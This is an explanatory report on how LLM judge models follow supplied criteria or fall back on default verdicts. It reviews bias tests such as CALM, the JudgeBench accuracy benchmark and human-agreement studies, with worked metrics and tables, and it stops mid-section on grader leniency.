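# How far AI judge models follow supplied criteria or their own defaults, compared across model families, sizes and benchmarks

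## Judge models, written criteria and default verdicts

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. The answers usually come from other LLMs, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach. Developers use their verdicts to rank models and to train new ones. Both uses assume that the judge applies the standard written in its prompt. It may instead fall back on preferences acquired in training, and since 2024 researchers have built tests to measure how often that happens and with which models.

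### The prompt and the verdict

A judge's prompt normally contains an instruction, some criteria, the question, and one or two answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives examples of a bad judge prompt and a good one. The bad one reads, in full: "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or B." The good one includes the question and both answers, lists accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, and asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each with a short justification, followed by a winner or a tie. Each of these four standards is a supplied criterion, and together they form a rubric. However, the good prompt doesn't specify how to combine the four scores to pick a winner.

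Some judges score one answer at a time, with a number or a pass/fail mark, while others choose between two answers shown side by side. Scoring answers singly removes position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which is why the dental study did so. Pairwise choice suits criteria that make little sense on an absolute scale, such as "more detailed". The two formats can also be combined. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score each answer alone and, on benchmarks of paired answers, derived the winner from the two scores.

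Verdicts can also become training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe how the AI company Anthropic used them to train an assistant. They took prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, generated two replies to each, and asked a model which was better according to a written principle from a short list, the "constitution". They trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for training the assistant by reinforcement learning. If the judge ignores the principle, its default preferences shape the labels and, through them, the assistant, even though the published constitution still lists the principle. Bai and colleagues tested their judges on 438 comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but this kind of test measures whether a model recognises the better reply, not whether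 its choice would change under a different principle.

### Default verdicts and conflict pairs

Give a judge two answers and the bad prompt above, and it will still pick a winner. That is its default verdict: the verdict it gives when the prompt supplies no specific criterion. Now add a criterion and ask again. If the criterion requires the other answer to win, the two answers form a conflict pair. Default-following means giving the default verdict on a conflict pair although the criterion requires the other one. The rate is then

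default-following rate = (conflict pairs on which the verdict with the criterion equals the verdict without it) ÷ (all conflict pairs).

The report uses this working definition, which is not a standard metric, to compare studies that measure slightly different things.

The restriction to conflict pairs matters because criteria and defaults usually agree in ordinary test sets. Suppose they favor the same answer in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that ignores the criterion and follows its default still scores 80%, and its failure shows only on the other 20 pairs, where it is always wrong. A judge that tries to follow the criterion but misreads one pair in five gets the same score.

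| Judge | Right on the 80 agreeing pairs | Right on the 20 conflict pairs | Overall accuracy | Default-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the criterion | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Follows it, misreads one pair in five | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Guesses at random | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

The last row is a warning about the measure itself. With only two possible winners, every miss on a conflict pair lands on the default verdict, whatever caused the miss. So a rate means little until one puts the miss rate on the agreeing pairs next to it. The judge that ignores the criterion misses 0% there and 100% on conflict pairs; the misreader misses 20% of both and the guesser 50% of both. Only the first shows a pull towards its default. (The comparison is a little too kind to the agreeing pairs. An unsure judge that falls back on its default there will be right by luck.)

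There is some reason to expect judge models to favor their own defaults over supplied criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, cites work by Hu and colleagues in which models often relied on their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) published the design closest to conflict pairs in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*. They started from votes on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For each pair of answers, they had GPT-4o describe what someone who preferred the first might value, and what someone who preferred the second might value. Judges then saw the pair with each description in turn as the criterion, so one criterion backed the original vote and the other opposed it.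 Without a criterion, the small open model Qwen3-4B matched the vote on 59.5% of pairs in one test set. With a criterion, it chose the answer the criterion favoured 86.2% of the time when the criterion backed the vote, and 78.6% when the criterion opposed it.

Part of the 7.6-point gap is probably default-following, but the gap is measured against human voters' preferences rather than the judge's own defaults. Qwen3-4B's default differed from the voters' choice on about four pairs in ten, so only about 59.5% of the vote-opposing cases were conflict pairs for it. If all its misses in that set (21.4% of cases) fell on conflict pairs, its default-following rate would be 36%, but the averages are also compatible with a much lower rate. Finding the actual rate would require matching verdicts pair by pair.

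Other studies use different methods to study the same question. *PReMISE* (2026) examines whether a rubric adds information beyond the verdict the judge would give without one. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), people label each pair of responses separately for each criterion, so the correct choice can differ between criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reverses a pass/fail criterion, keeps the answer fixed, and counts how often the verdict reverses too. This design takes fewer resources because it needs no default verdict, but it cannot identify what a judge relied on instead of the criterion when its verdict stayed the same.

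### Cues, mistakes and human raters

Default-following is easy to confuse with sensitivity to irrelevant cues. Bias tests such as CALM, from 2024, measure that sensitivity by changing something in the prompt that should make no difference and checking whether the verdict changes. Default-following is a failure to change the verdict when the supplied criteria require it. A judge whose verdict never changed would therefore pass every bias test of this kind while ignoring every criterion.

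Position bias can be mistaken for a default preference. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict with and without the criterion, so on conflict pairs it would count as a perfect default-follower even though its verdicts don't depend on what the answers say. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (test-retest reliability of 0.992), yet one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. The remedy is to run every pair in both orders and accept a default verdict only if the same answer wins both times.

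A judge may follow the criterion but get the facts wrong, by miscounting words or missing an error in a proof. JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs in which exactly one answer is verifiably correct, tests for such mistakes about the answers. Researchers can separate these mistakes from failures to follow the criterion by telling the judge how the answers compare on each criterion. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) built simple tasks with five yes/no criteria and looked at pairs where one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Working from the raw text, six open-weight judges got between 44.6% and 75.3% of these easy pairs right. When the prompt listed which answer won on each criterion, all six got every pair right. These judges could apply the rule, so their errors on the easy pairs came from reading the answers.

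Published studies most often report how much a judge disagrees with human raters, but this can misrepresent how well the judge follows the criteria. A judge may apply a criterion exactly and still disagree with raters who used unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests this happens in essay grading, where the meaning of a score level can depend on knowing that the essays come from language learners, though the study could not rule out other causes, such as a reluctance to give top marks. A judge may also agree with human raters when the rubric supports no verdict. Pan and colleagues give the example of two replies to "How can I get to campus?" One names two options and mentions cost, and the other picks one option and stays under twelve words. Each reply is better on two of the four criteria, and the criteria have no weights, so the rubric does not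 determine a winner. A judge that matches the human choice here has not done so by following the rubric. For the same reason, the pair cannot serve as a conflict pair.

Studies of human agreement often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Say a judge and a person agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If both choose the first answer half the time, chance alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. If both choose the first answer 80 times in 100, chance gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 80% agreement is worth only 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

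Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human-judged comparisons, has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the drop to chance agreement, which they set at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (first, second, tie). But the kappa formula gives 0.78 when chance agreement is one third, so chance explains only part of the drop. Their 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap, so percentages and kappas from the same table may not describe the same pairs.

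Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that occurs because a judge's default verdict matches the criterion's. The judge in the first row of the table above ignores the criterion and is right on 80 pairs. It would still have a respectable kappa of 0.60 against the criterion's labels if first and second answers won equally often.

### The noise floor

A judge's verdict can also change when someone sends the same prompt again, and how often this happens is the judge's noise floor. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured average flip rates of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini over 29 tasks at temperature 1, a setting that lets the model vary its wording at random. For each judge, eight of the questions had flip rates above 20%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, but it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only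 61.3% of cases.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a judge's scores fully repeatable. Kim and colleagues ran the same prompts twice at that setting, with seven judges on five benchmarks, and the scores matched exactly between 64.3% and 97.7% of the time, which means noise floors from 2.3% to 35.7%. The highest noise floor comes from a ten-point scale, where a judge can more easily miss its earlier score by a point, so it is not directly comparable with a flip between two answers. To isolate the effect of changing the rubric's numbering, they take the agreement between two identical runs and subtract the agreement that remains after the change.

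Noise distorts measurements of default-following by occasionally pushing a judge off the criterion and by making some agreeing pairs look like conflict pairs. If the judge in the 100-pair example departs from its usual verdict one time in ten, then on a single run without the criterion, 8 of the 80 agreeing pairs will look like conflict pairs, and so will 18 of the 20 real ones. Nearly a third of the apparent conflict pairs are therefore false. Anyone measuring the rate should run the default prompt several times and keep only the pairs on which the verdict stays the same.

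### A hard case

Suppose a judge model is comparing two answers to the question of when the Berlin Wall fell. One is "1988" and the other is "It fell on 9 November 1989, when East Germany opened its border crossings." The only criterion in the prompt is to prefer the shorter answer, but the judge picks the longer, correct one.

By the definition above, this is default-following, provided the judge also picks the longer answer when the prompt has no criterion. But several of the other explanations also fit. Asking the judge which answer is shorter would expose a miscount, and repeating the prompt in both orders would expose noise or position bias. Verbosity bias, favouring an answer because it is longer, is also possible, although Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, at least under the one prompt template they used. A better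 test is to replace "1988." with "1989." If the judge then picks the short answer, it had overridden the criterion because of accuracy, not length.

Many people would also read "prefer the shorter answer" as a rule for choosing between correct answers, and a human rater might well agree with the judge. But the literal criterion still requires "1988.", so the pair counts against the judge. A benchmark full of such pairs would produce a high default-following rate for a model that interprets instructions the way most people do. Adding "even if it contains errors" to the criterion would remove the ambiguity.

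## Resistance to irrelevant cues in the CALM tests

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a suite of automatic tests for twelve biases. These include verbosity bias, one possible explanation for the Berlin Wall verdict. Most of the tests check whether an irrelevant cue changes the judge's choice between two answers. Newer models have since replaced all six judges in the study, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still in use. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) repeated nine of the tests on current judges.

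### The twelve biases

Four of the cues are in the text of an answer. For verbosity bias, GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse answer with sentences that repeat its content. For sentiment bias, it rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. For authority bias, it invented a book reference, web address or quotation to follow the answer. For fallacy oversight, the failure to notice faulty reasoning, it made the better answer's reasoning faulty but kept its conclusion. The faults were obvious, as in one rewritten sum where the price of a magazine "dances with the uncertainty of half a book's soul".

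Five more cues don't change the wording of either answer. One swaps the order of the answers (position bias), and another replaces "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names such as GPT-4 and Llama-7B (compassion fade). The other three add a sentence to the prompt claiming that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer (bandwagon), that one assistant loves pasta (distraction), or that one assistant's true identity is, for example, female or a refugee (diversity). *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used earlier versions of the bandwagon and distraction cues, telling judges that 85% of people preferred "System Star" or that System Star liked oranges and apples.

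The remaining three biases concern the judge's own reasoning and answers. Chain-of-thought bias is a change in accuracy when the prompt tells the judge to solve the question step by step before comparing answers. CALM tests self-enhancement, its name for self-preference, by having the judge score its own answers and those of other models without being told which model wrote them. It tests refinement awareness by having the judge score a polished answer alone, and then together with the draft it came from.

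Ye and colleagues drew the questions from three datasets:

- The alignment set has 439 questions from five public collections of preferred and rejected answers, on subjects from code to role play. The bandwagon, authority, diversity and self-enhancement tests used only 150 of them.
- The fact-related set has 500 questions: 150 from each of the maths collections GSM8K and MATH, and 200 from ScienceQA. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers, and the worse one had to be as correct and complete as the better one but less clear and coherent.
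- The refinement set has 500 questions, mostly open-ended ones whose answers leave room for polishing.

The judges were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and Alibaba's open model Qwen2-72B, all at temperature 0.7. In the robustness tests, they received nearly the same prompt every time. It lists six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and instructs the judge not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names.

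### Robustness and noise

Each judge gives three verdicts on a pair, two on the original prompt and one on the prompt with the cue. Two rates follow:

robustness rate = (pairs on which the verdict with the cue equals the first verdict without it) ÷ (all pairs)

consistency rate = (pairs on which the second verdict without the cue equals the first) ÷ (all pairs).

The noise floor is one minus the consistency rate, which is the share of verdicts a judge repeats when nothing has changed. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond noise. If the robustness rate is 0.85 and the consistency rate is 0.86, for example, the cue had almost no effect. Ye and colleagues did not make this subtraction, but Lukassen and colleagues did in their rerun, and the figures in brackets below apply it to the 2024 rates.

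| | ChatGPT | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | GLM-4 | Claude 3.5 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.900 (0.098) | 0.915 (0.075) | 0.977 (0.021) | 0.887 (0.083) | 0.952 (0.047) | 0.884 (0.110) |
| Sentiment | 0.804 (0.194) | 0.653 (0.337) | 0.699 (0.299) | 0.679 (0.291) | 0.660 (0.339) | 0.651 (0.343) |
| Fallacy oversight | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.935 |
| *Consistency, fact-related set* | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
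| Position | 0.566 (0.340) | 0.818 (0.038) | 0.776 (0.149) | 0.781 (0.103) | 0.832 (0.083) | 0.760 (0.144) |
| Compassion fade | 0.862 (0.044) | 0.858 (−0.002) | 0.868 (0.057) | 0.835 (0.049) | 0.875 (0.040) | 0.877 (0.027) |
| Bandwagon | 0.688 (0.218) | 0.638 (0.218) | 0.791 (0.134) | 0.690 (0.194) | 0.610 (0.305) | 0.710 (0.194) |
| Authority | 0.662 (0.244) | 0.846 (0.010) | 0.787 (0.138) | 0.796 (0.088) | 0.865 (0.050) | 0.779 (0.125) |
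| Distraction | 0.713 (0.193) | 0.729 (0.127) | 0.790 (0.135) | 0.814 (0.070) | 0.878 (0.037) | 0.785 (0.119) |
| Diversity | 0.679 (0.227) | 0.855 (0.001) | 0.814 (0.111) | 0.788 (0.096) | 0.914 (0.001) | 0.826 (0.078) |
| *Consistency, alignment set* | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.925 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 0.904 |

The fallacy row has no brackets because changing the verdict is correct in that test. The originally better answer no longer makes sense, so the other answer should win.

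No judge is the most resistant to every cue. When the answers are swapped, ChatGPT loses 0.340, GPT-4o 0.149 and GPT-4-Turbo only 0.038. Under an emotional tone, ChatGPT does best, with a loss of 0.194, while GPT-4-Turbo loses 0.337, Claude 3.5 0.339 and Qwen2 0.343. Notes about pasta or identity hardly affect Claude 3.5, but it has the largest loss of any judge, 0.305, when the prompt claims that a majority favors one answer. In a separate test, Claude was asked to find biases in a judging prompt and correctly identified this bandwagon cue 92% of the time.

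Subtracting the noise also changes some rankings. Claude 3.5 has the highest raw robustness to position, but GPT-4-Turbo has a smaller loss after the subtraction. Under bandwagon cues, ChatGPT has higher raw robustness than GPT-4-Turbo (0.688 against 0.638), but both have a noise-adjusted loss of 0.218.

Even that tie is doubtful, because a chance flip sometimes undoes a flip that the cue caused. Lukassen and colleagues give an example in which a cue flips 20 verdicts in 100 and chance flips 10. Chance turns back about 2 of the 20 and flips about 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts change, and subtracting 10 leaves 16 instead of 20. If cue and chance act independently,

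measured loss = true effect × (2 × consistency rate − 1).

The bandwagon effect under this formula is about 0.31 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.27 for ChatGPT. Lukassen and colleagues still use plain subtraction because chance and cues probably don't act independently, as both tend to flip close decisions.

Small gaps in the table deserve little weight. Ye and colleagues reported no error margins, and a rate based on 150 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. They also measured consistency once per dataset, rather than on the 150 questions used for the bandwagon, authority and diversity rows.

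The averages for sentiment hide a large gap between rewriting the better answer and rewriting the worse one. GPT-4o kept its verdict on 34.3% of pairs when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a sad tone, and on 98.3% when the sad answer was the worse one. Except for ChatGPT, which had a smaller gap, the judges showed much the same pattern with sad, angry and fearful rewrites. Cheerful rewrites changed fewer verdicts. The judges were marking emotional answers down, which lowers accuracy only when the emotional answer is the better one.

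One published example of bandwagon bias is ambiguous. GPT-4-Turbo compared two descriptions of fresh bread and chose A, then switched to B after reading that 70% of people preferred B. But its first explanation praised A for mentioning butter and the aroma in the kitchen, details that appear in B. Either the judge confused the labels or the example was printed with them swapped, so the majority opinion may not have caused the switch.

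### The scores for self-enhancement

Self-enhancement needs a different measure, because the judge scores single answers from 1 to 10:

error = |1 − (average score the judge gives its own answers) ÷ (average score other models give the same answers)|.

Qwen2 has the largest error, 16.1%, followed by ChatGPT at 8.91% and Claude 3.5 at 7.48%. GPT-4o has 1.74%, GLM-4 1.18% and GPT-4-Turbo 1.16%.

This ratio is a weak measure of self-preference. It uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a judge scored its own answers higher or lower than the other models did. ChatGPT's 8.91% comes from scoring its own answers lower (5.21 against 5.72). The ratio also can't distinguish self-preference from generous scoring overall. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 on average, and the other models gave them 6.58. A judge that added 1.06 points to every model's answers would have the same 16.1% with no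 preference for its own. Ruling that out would require comparing the judge's scores for other models' answers with the scores those answers get from other judges.

The refinement awareness test uses the same kind of ratio and has the same problem. In the published example, GPT-4o scores a polished answer 7 on its own and 8 when it also sees the draft. On average, however, it scored polished answers lower with the refinement history (7.20) than without it (7.44).

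### The rerun of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues retested two of the original judges, ChatGPT and GPT-4o, alongside five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table compares the judges' losses beyond noise, rounded to two decimal places.

| Cue | ChatGPT, 2024 | ChatGPT, rerun | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4o, rerun | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
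| Sentiment | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Position | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Bandwagon | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Compassion fade | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Distraction | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Diversity | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
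| Verbosity | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

Position bias has nearly gone in the newer judges. The reaction to tone has not weakened at all.

Both studies used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so comparing the GPT-4o columns is a useful check on CALM itself. The sentiment results agree almost exactly, but the effects of bandwagon, distraction and diversity cues were much smaller in the rerun. Several differences in set-up could explain this. The rerun used temperature 0 for the two older judges, measured consistency on the same questions as robustness, and used all 439 alignment questions for the bandwagon and diversity tests.

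Lukassen and colleagues also found problems in CALM's released files. The better answer always comes first, so a judge that favours the first position looks accurate. Such a judge may also seem to resist cues on the second answer, which might be why ChatGPT's verbosity loss grew once the rerun shuffled the order. Most of the fake citations were attached to the wrong questions, so the rerun generated new ones.

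The results also depend on which of the two answers contains the cue. CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding passes easily. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the 2026 judges' scores fell by between 0.10 and 0.19. Fake citations had a larger effect. Adding one to the worse answer raised the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 31%. Ye and colleagues had described authority bias as trust in citations, but ChatGPT was the only judge in the rerun that still favored answers with citations.

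Other papers include models from 2025. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers bandwagon, authority, position and distraction cues, and tests prompts that warn the judge about each one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies a separate test suite, JudgeBiasBench, to judges including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

### From cues to criteria

None of the robustness tests replaces the six criteria, so a judge that never changed its verdict would pass all of them except fallacy oversight, which changes the answer being judged.

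The position, verbosity and compassion-fade tests bear more directly on whether judges follow supplied criteria, because the prompt explicitly tells the judge not to use order, length or names. When ChatGPT changed its choice after a swap in answer order, it failed to follow that instruction, which looks like a default overriding the prompt. Confirming this would require removing the instruction to see whether the bias grows, but Ye and colleagues kept it in throughout.

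The prompt doesn't forbid judges from considering tone or citations, and a judge may have good reason to react to them. Claude 3.5 first preferred a plain explanation of why "laughter" isn't on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". After that explanation was rewritten in an angry tone, with phrases such as "not rocket science" and "Get it right!", Claude switched to the other answer because the confrontational tone might put users off. A customer service rubric would require that switch. (Both answers also wrongly place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, and the judge missed it both times.) An invented citation could likewise count against an answer judged on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues add that the rewrites may have made answers less clear as well as more emotional, and that some rewrites changed almost every judge's choice while others changed almost none.

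The same pairs could test whether a judge follows its own defaults if the criterion were varied. The judge could compare the angry and plain answers once under "ignore tone" and once under "prefer the calmer answer". If it marks the angry answer down as heavily under the first criterion as under the second, it is applying its default preference on tone.

Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They asked about each pair six times, naming one criterion each time. Emotional rewrites were supposed to leave an answer's content unchanged, but they lowered its average probability by 0.259 when the criterion was helpfulness and by 0.246 when it was accuracy. Only creativity differed clearly, with a drop of 0.144. The models seem to have used one overall impression to judge several criteria. But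 each question also told them to choose the assistant that answered the user better, so the instructions partly allowed this.

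## Correct answers and human agreement in JudgeBench and the "judging the judges" studies

A judge model can be unaffected by every cue in CALM and still pick the wrong answer. To measure how often judges are right, researchers compare the judges' verdicts with reference verdicts. JudgeBench derives these from problems with checkable answers, while other studies get them from human graders.

### How JudgeBench builds and scores its pairs

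In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) judge an answer first by whether it addresses what the user asked, then by correctness, and last by style. If the question is the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. JudgeBench uses no human votes because, they argue, human raters tend to put style before correctness on hard problems and reward wrong answers that are long or sound plausible.

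JudgeBench takes questions from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and coding contests, all with a known answer or an automatic test. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and a program marks the attempts. On the exam, puzzle and maths questions, GPT-4o-mini also marks the attempts, and Tan and colleagues discard any on which the two markers disagree. In one case, the program failed a correct answer because it ended in "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII". They keep only the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and pair a right attempt with a wrong one. This gives 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

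The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge gains little by favouring one model's style or its own family. Length doesn't help either, since correct answers average 562 tokens (word fragments) and incorrect ones 561. The drawback is that the pairs are hardest for the model that wrote them. When Tan and colleagues built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

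Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It scores a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Two ties count as wrong, as does a choice that changes with the order.

The 50% guessing rate that Tan and colleagues compare the scores with is too high for this rule. A judge that tosses a coin each time is right in both orders on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. A judge would score 50% if it chose by an irrelevant feature of the answers and stuck to that choice in both orders.

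### The scores of 2024

The study covers ordinary models prompted to judge, fine-tuned judges, which are models trained further on examples of judging, and one multi-agent judge, in which two copies of GPT-4o discuss the answers. It also covers reward models, which give each answer a number instead of writing a verdict. In the table, 8B means 8 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size.

| Type | Judge | Score |
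|---|---|---|
| Prompted | GPT-4o, bare prompt | 50.9% |
| Prompted | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 56.6% |
| Prompted | Google's Vertex AI evaluation service | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Skywork, 8B and 70B | 53.4% and 57.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Prometheus 2, three versions | 34.9% to 40.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Auto-J | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned | JudgeLM, 7B to 33B | 25.1% to 35.7% |
| Fine-tuned | PandaLM | 13.1% |
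| Multi-agent | ChatEval | 34.0% |
| Reward models | Five models, 2B to 27B | 59.4% to 64.3% |

Some of the lowest scores have mechanical causes. PandaLM returned a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. PandaLM and JudgeLM accept only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

With the Arena-Hard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, Llama 3.1 405B 56.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 33.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.4%, and a later revision of the paper added o3-mini, which scored 80.9%. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 96.4% in tests by Norman and colleagues. However, they scored only one judgment per pair, and GPT-4o gets 66.7% under that rule.

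The both-order rule also distorts the comparison with reward models. Tan and colleagues conclude that these generally beat LLM judges and perform on a par with much more powerful models. But a reward model scores each answer alone, so it can't lose points by flipping its verdict when the order changes. Skywork offers a fair comparison, because it trained both a judge and a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B. The judge was right in both orders on 53.4% of pairs and flipped on another 18.9%. Each flip means one right verdict out of two, so its accuracy per judgment was 53.4 + 18.9 ÷ 2, or about 62.9%. The reward model scored 62.3%, so it had no advantage on that measure.

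In JudgeBench, a model's accuracy as a judge is close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two accuracies differ more within subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas GPT-4o was better at judging maths (75.0%) than at solving it (58.9%).

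### The criterion in JudgeBench

JudgeBench labels every pair by correctness, but most of its prompts don't make correctness the only criterion. The bare prompt instructs the judge to pick the better output for the given instruction and names no criterion, so the 50.9% measures GPT-4o's default verdicts. The Arena-Hard prompt instructs the judge to write its own solution, correct any mistakes in the two answers, and then consider helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where needed, creativity. Google's prompt lists instruction following, completeness, fluency and use of the supplied context. Only the Prometheus 2 judges received a rubric limited to factual correctness.

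The longer Arena-Hard prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 5.7 points. It added criteria, a reference solution and room to reason all at once, so the gain doesn't measure how well GPT-4o follows criteria.

Some JudgeBench pairs are technically conflict pairs, because the judge's default verdict is the wrong answer and the criterion "prefer the correct answer" requires the other one. But a judge that picks the wrong answer to a hard physics question probably didn't recognise the other as correct. The close match between solving and judging suggests that most misses are mistakes about which answer is correct. When a judge can tell which answer is right, it usually prefers that answer by default, so the criterion would rarely change its verdict.

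### Grading trivia against human markers

Three papers share the main title *Judging the Judges*. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compare judges with human graders, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) study position bias, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) evaluates ways of reducing judges' biases.

Thakur and colleagues chose an easy task so that disagreement would reflect the judges rather than the questions. Nine "exam-taker" models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with reference answers. The models were Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version, plus GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven LLM judges each saw the question, the reference answers and one model's answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Two simple string-matching programs also judged the answers. One of them, "contains", passes any answer that includes a reference answer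 word for word.

Three people first graded 1,200 answers, and on average each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. After that, the human grade for each answer came from one person.

An early version of the paper reported Cohen's kappa, and the later one uses Scott's π. The formula is the same, except that the chance agreement p_e comes from both raters' labels pooled together. With two labels, p_e = c² + (1 − c)², where c is the average of the two raters' shares of "correct". Suppose a person passes 50 answers in 100 and a judge passes the same 50 and 20 more. They agree on 80. Kappa uses each rater's own pass rate, which gives p_e = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 and κ = 0.60. For π, c is 0.6, p_e is 0.52, and π is 0.58. The judge's leniency costs it slightly more under π. (The paper explains π this way in one appendix and prints kappa's formula under π's name in another, so it's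 unclear which one produced the results. At these values it hardly matters.)

The table gives each judge's π and the average share of answers it passed across the nine exam-takers, calculated from the published marks.

| Judge | Scott's π | Average mark given |
|---|---|---|
| *Human graders* | 0.96 | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6% |
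| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 74.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 79.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 74.5% |
| "Contains" program | 0.64 | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 71.8% |

Raw agreement hides much of this spread. Llama 3 8B agrees with people on well over 80% of answers but has a π of only 0.59. Average marks can also mislead. Gemma 2B's average mark is close to the human average even though it often marks wrong answers as correct.

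A poor grader can still rank models well if its errors are consistent. The "contains" program marks far too strictly, yet its ranking of the exam-taker models has a 0.99 correlation with the human ranking, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B. An accurate leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the judge graded each answer by the stated standard.

### Leniency and partial answers

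To estimate leniency, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge gives the right grade with probability P_c and otherwise passes the answer with probability P_+, whatever its content. Then

share of right answers passed = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

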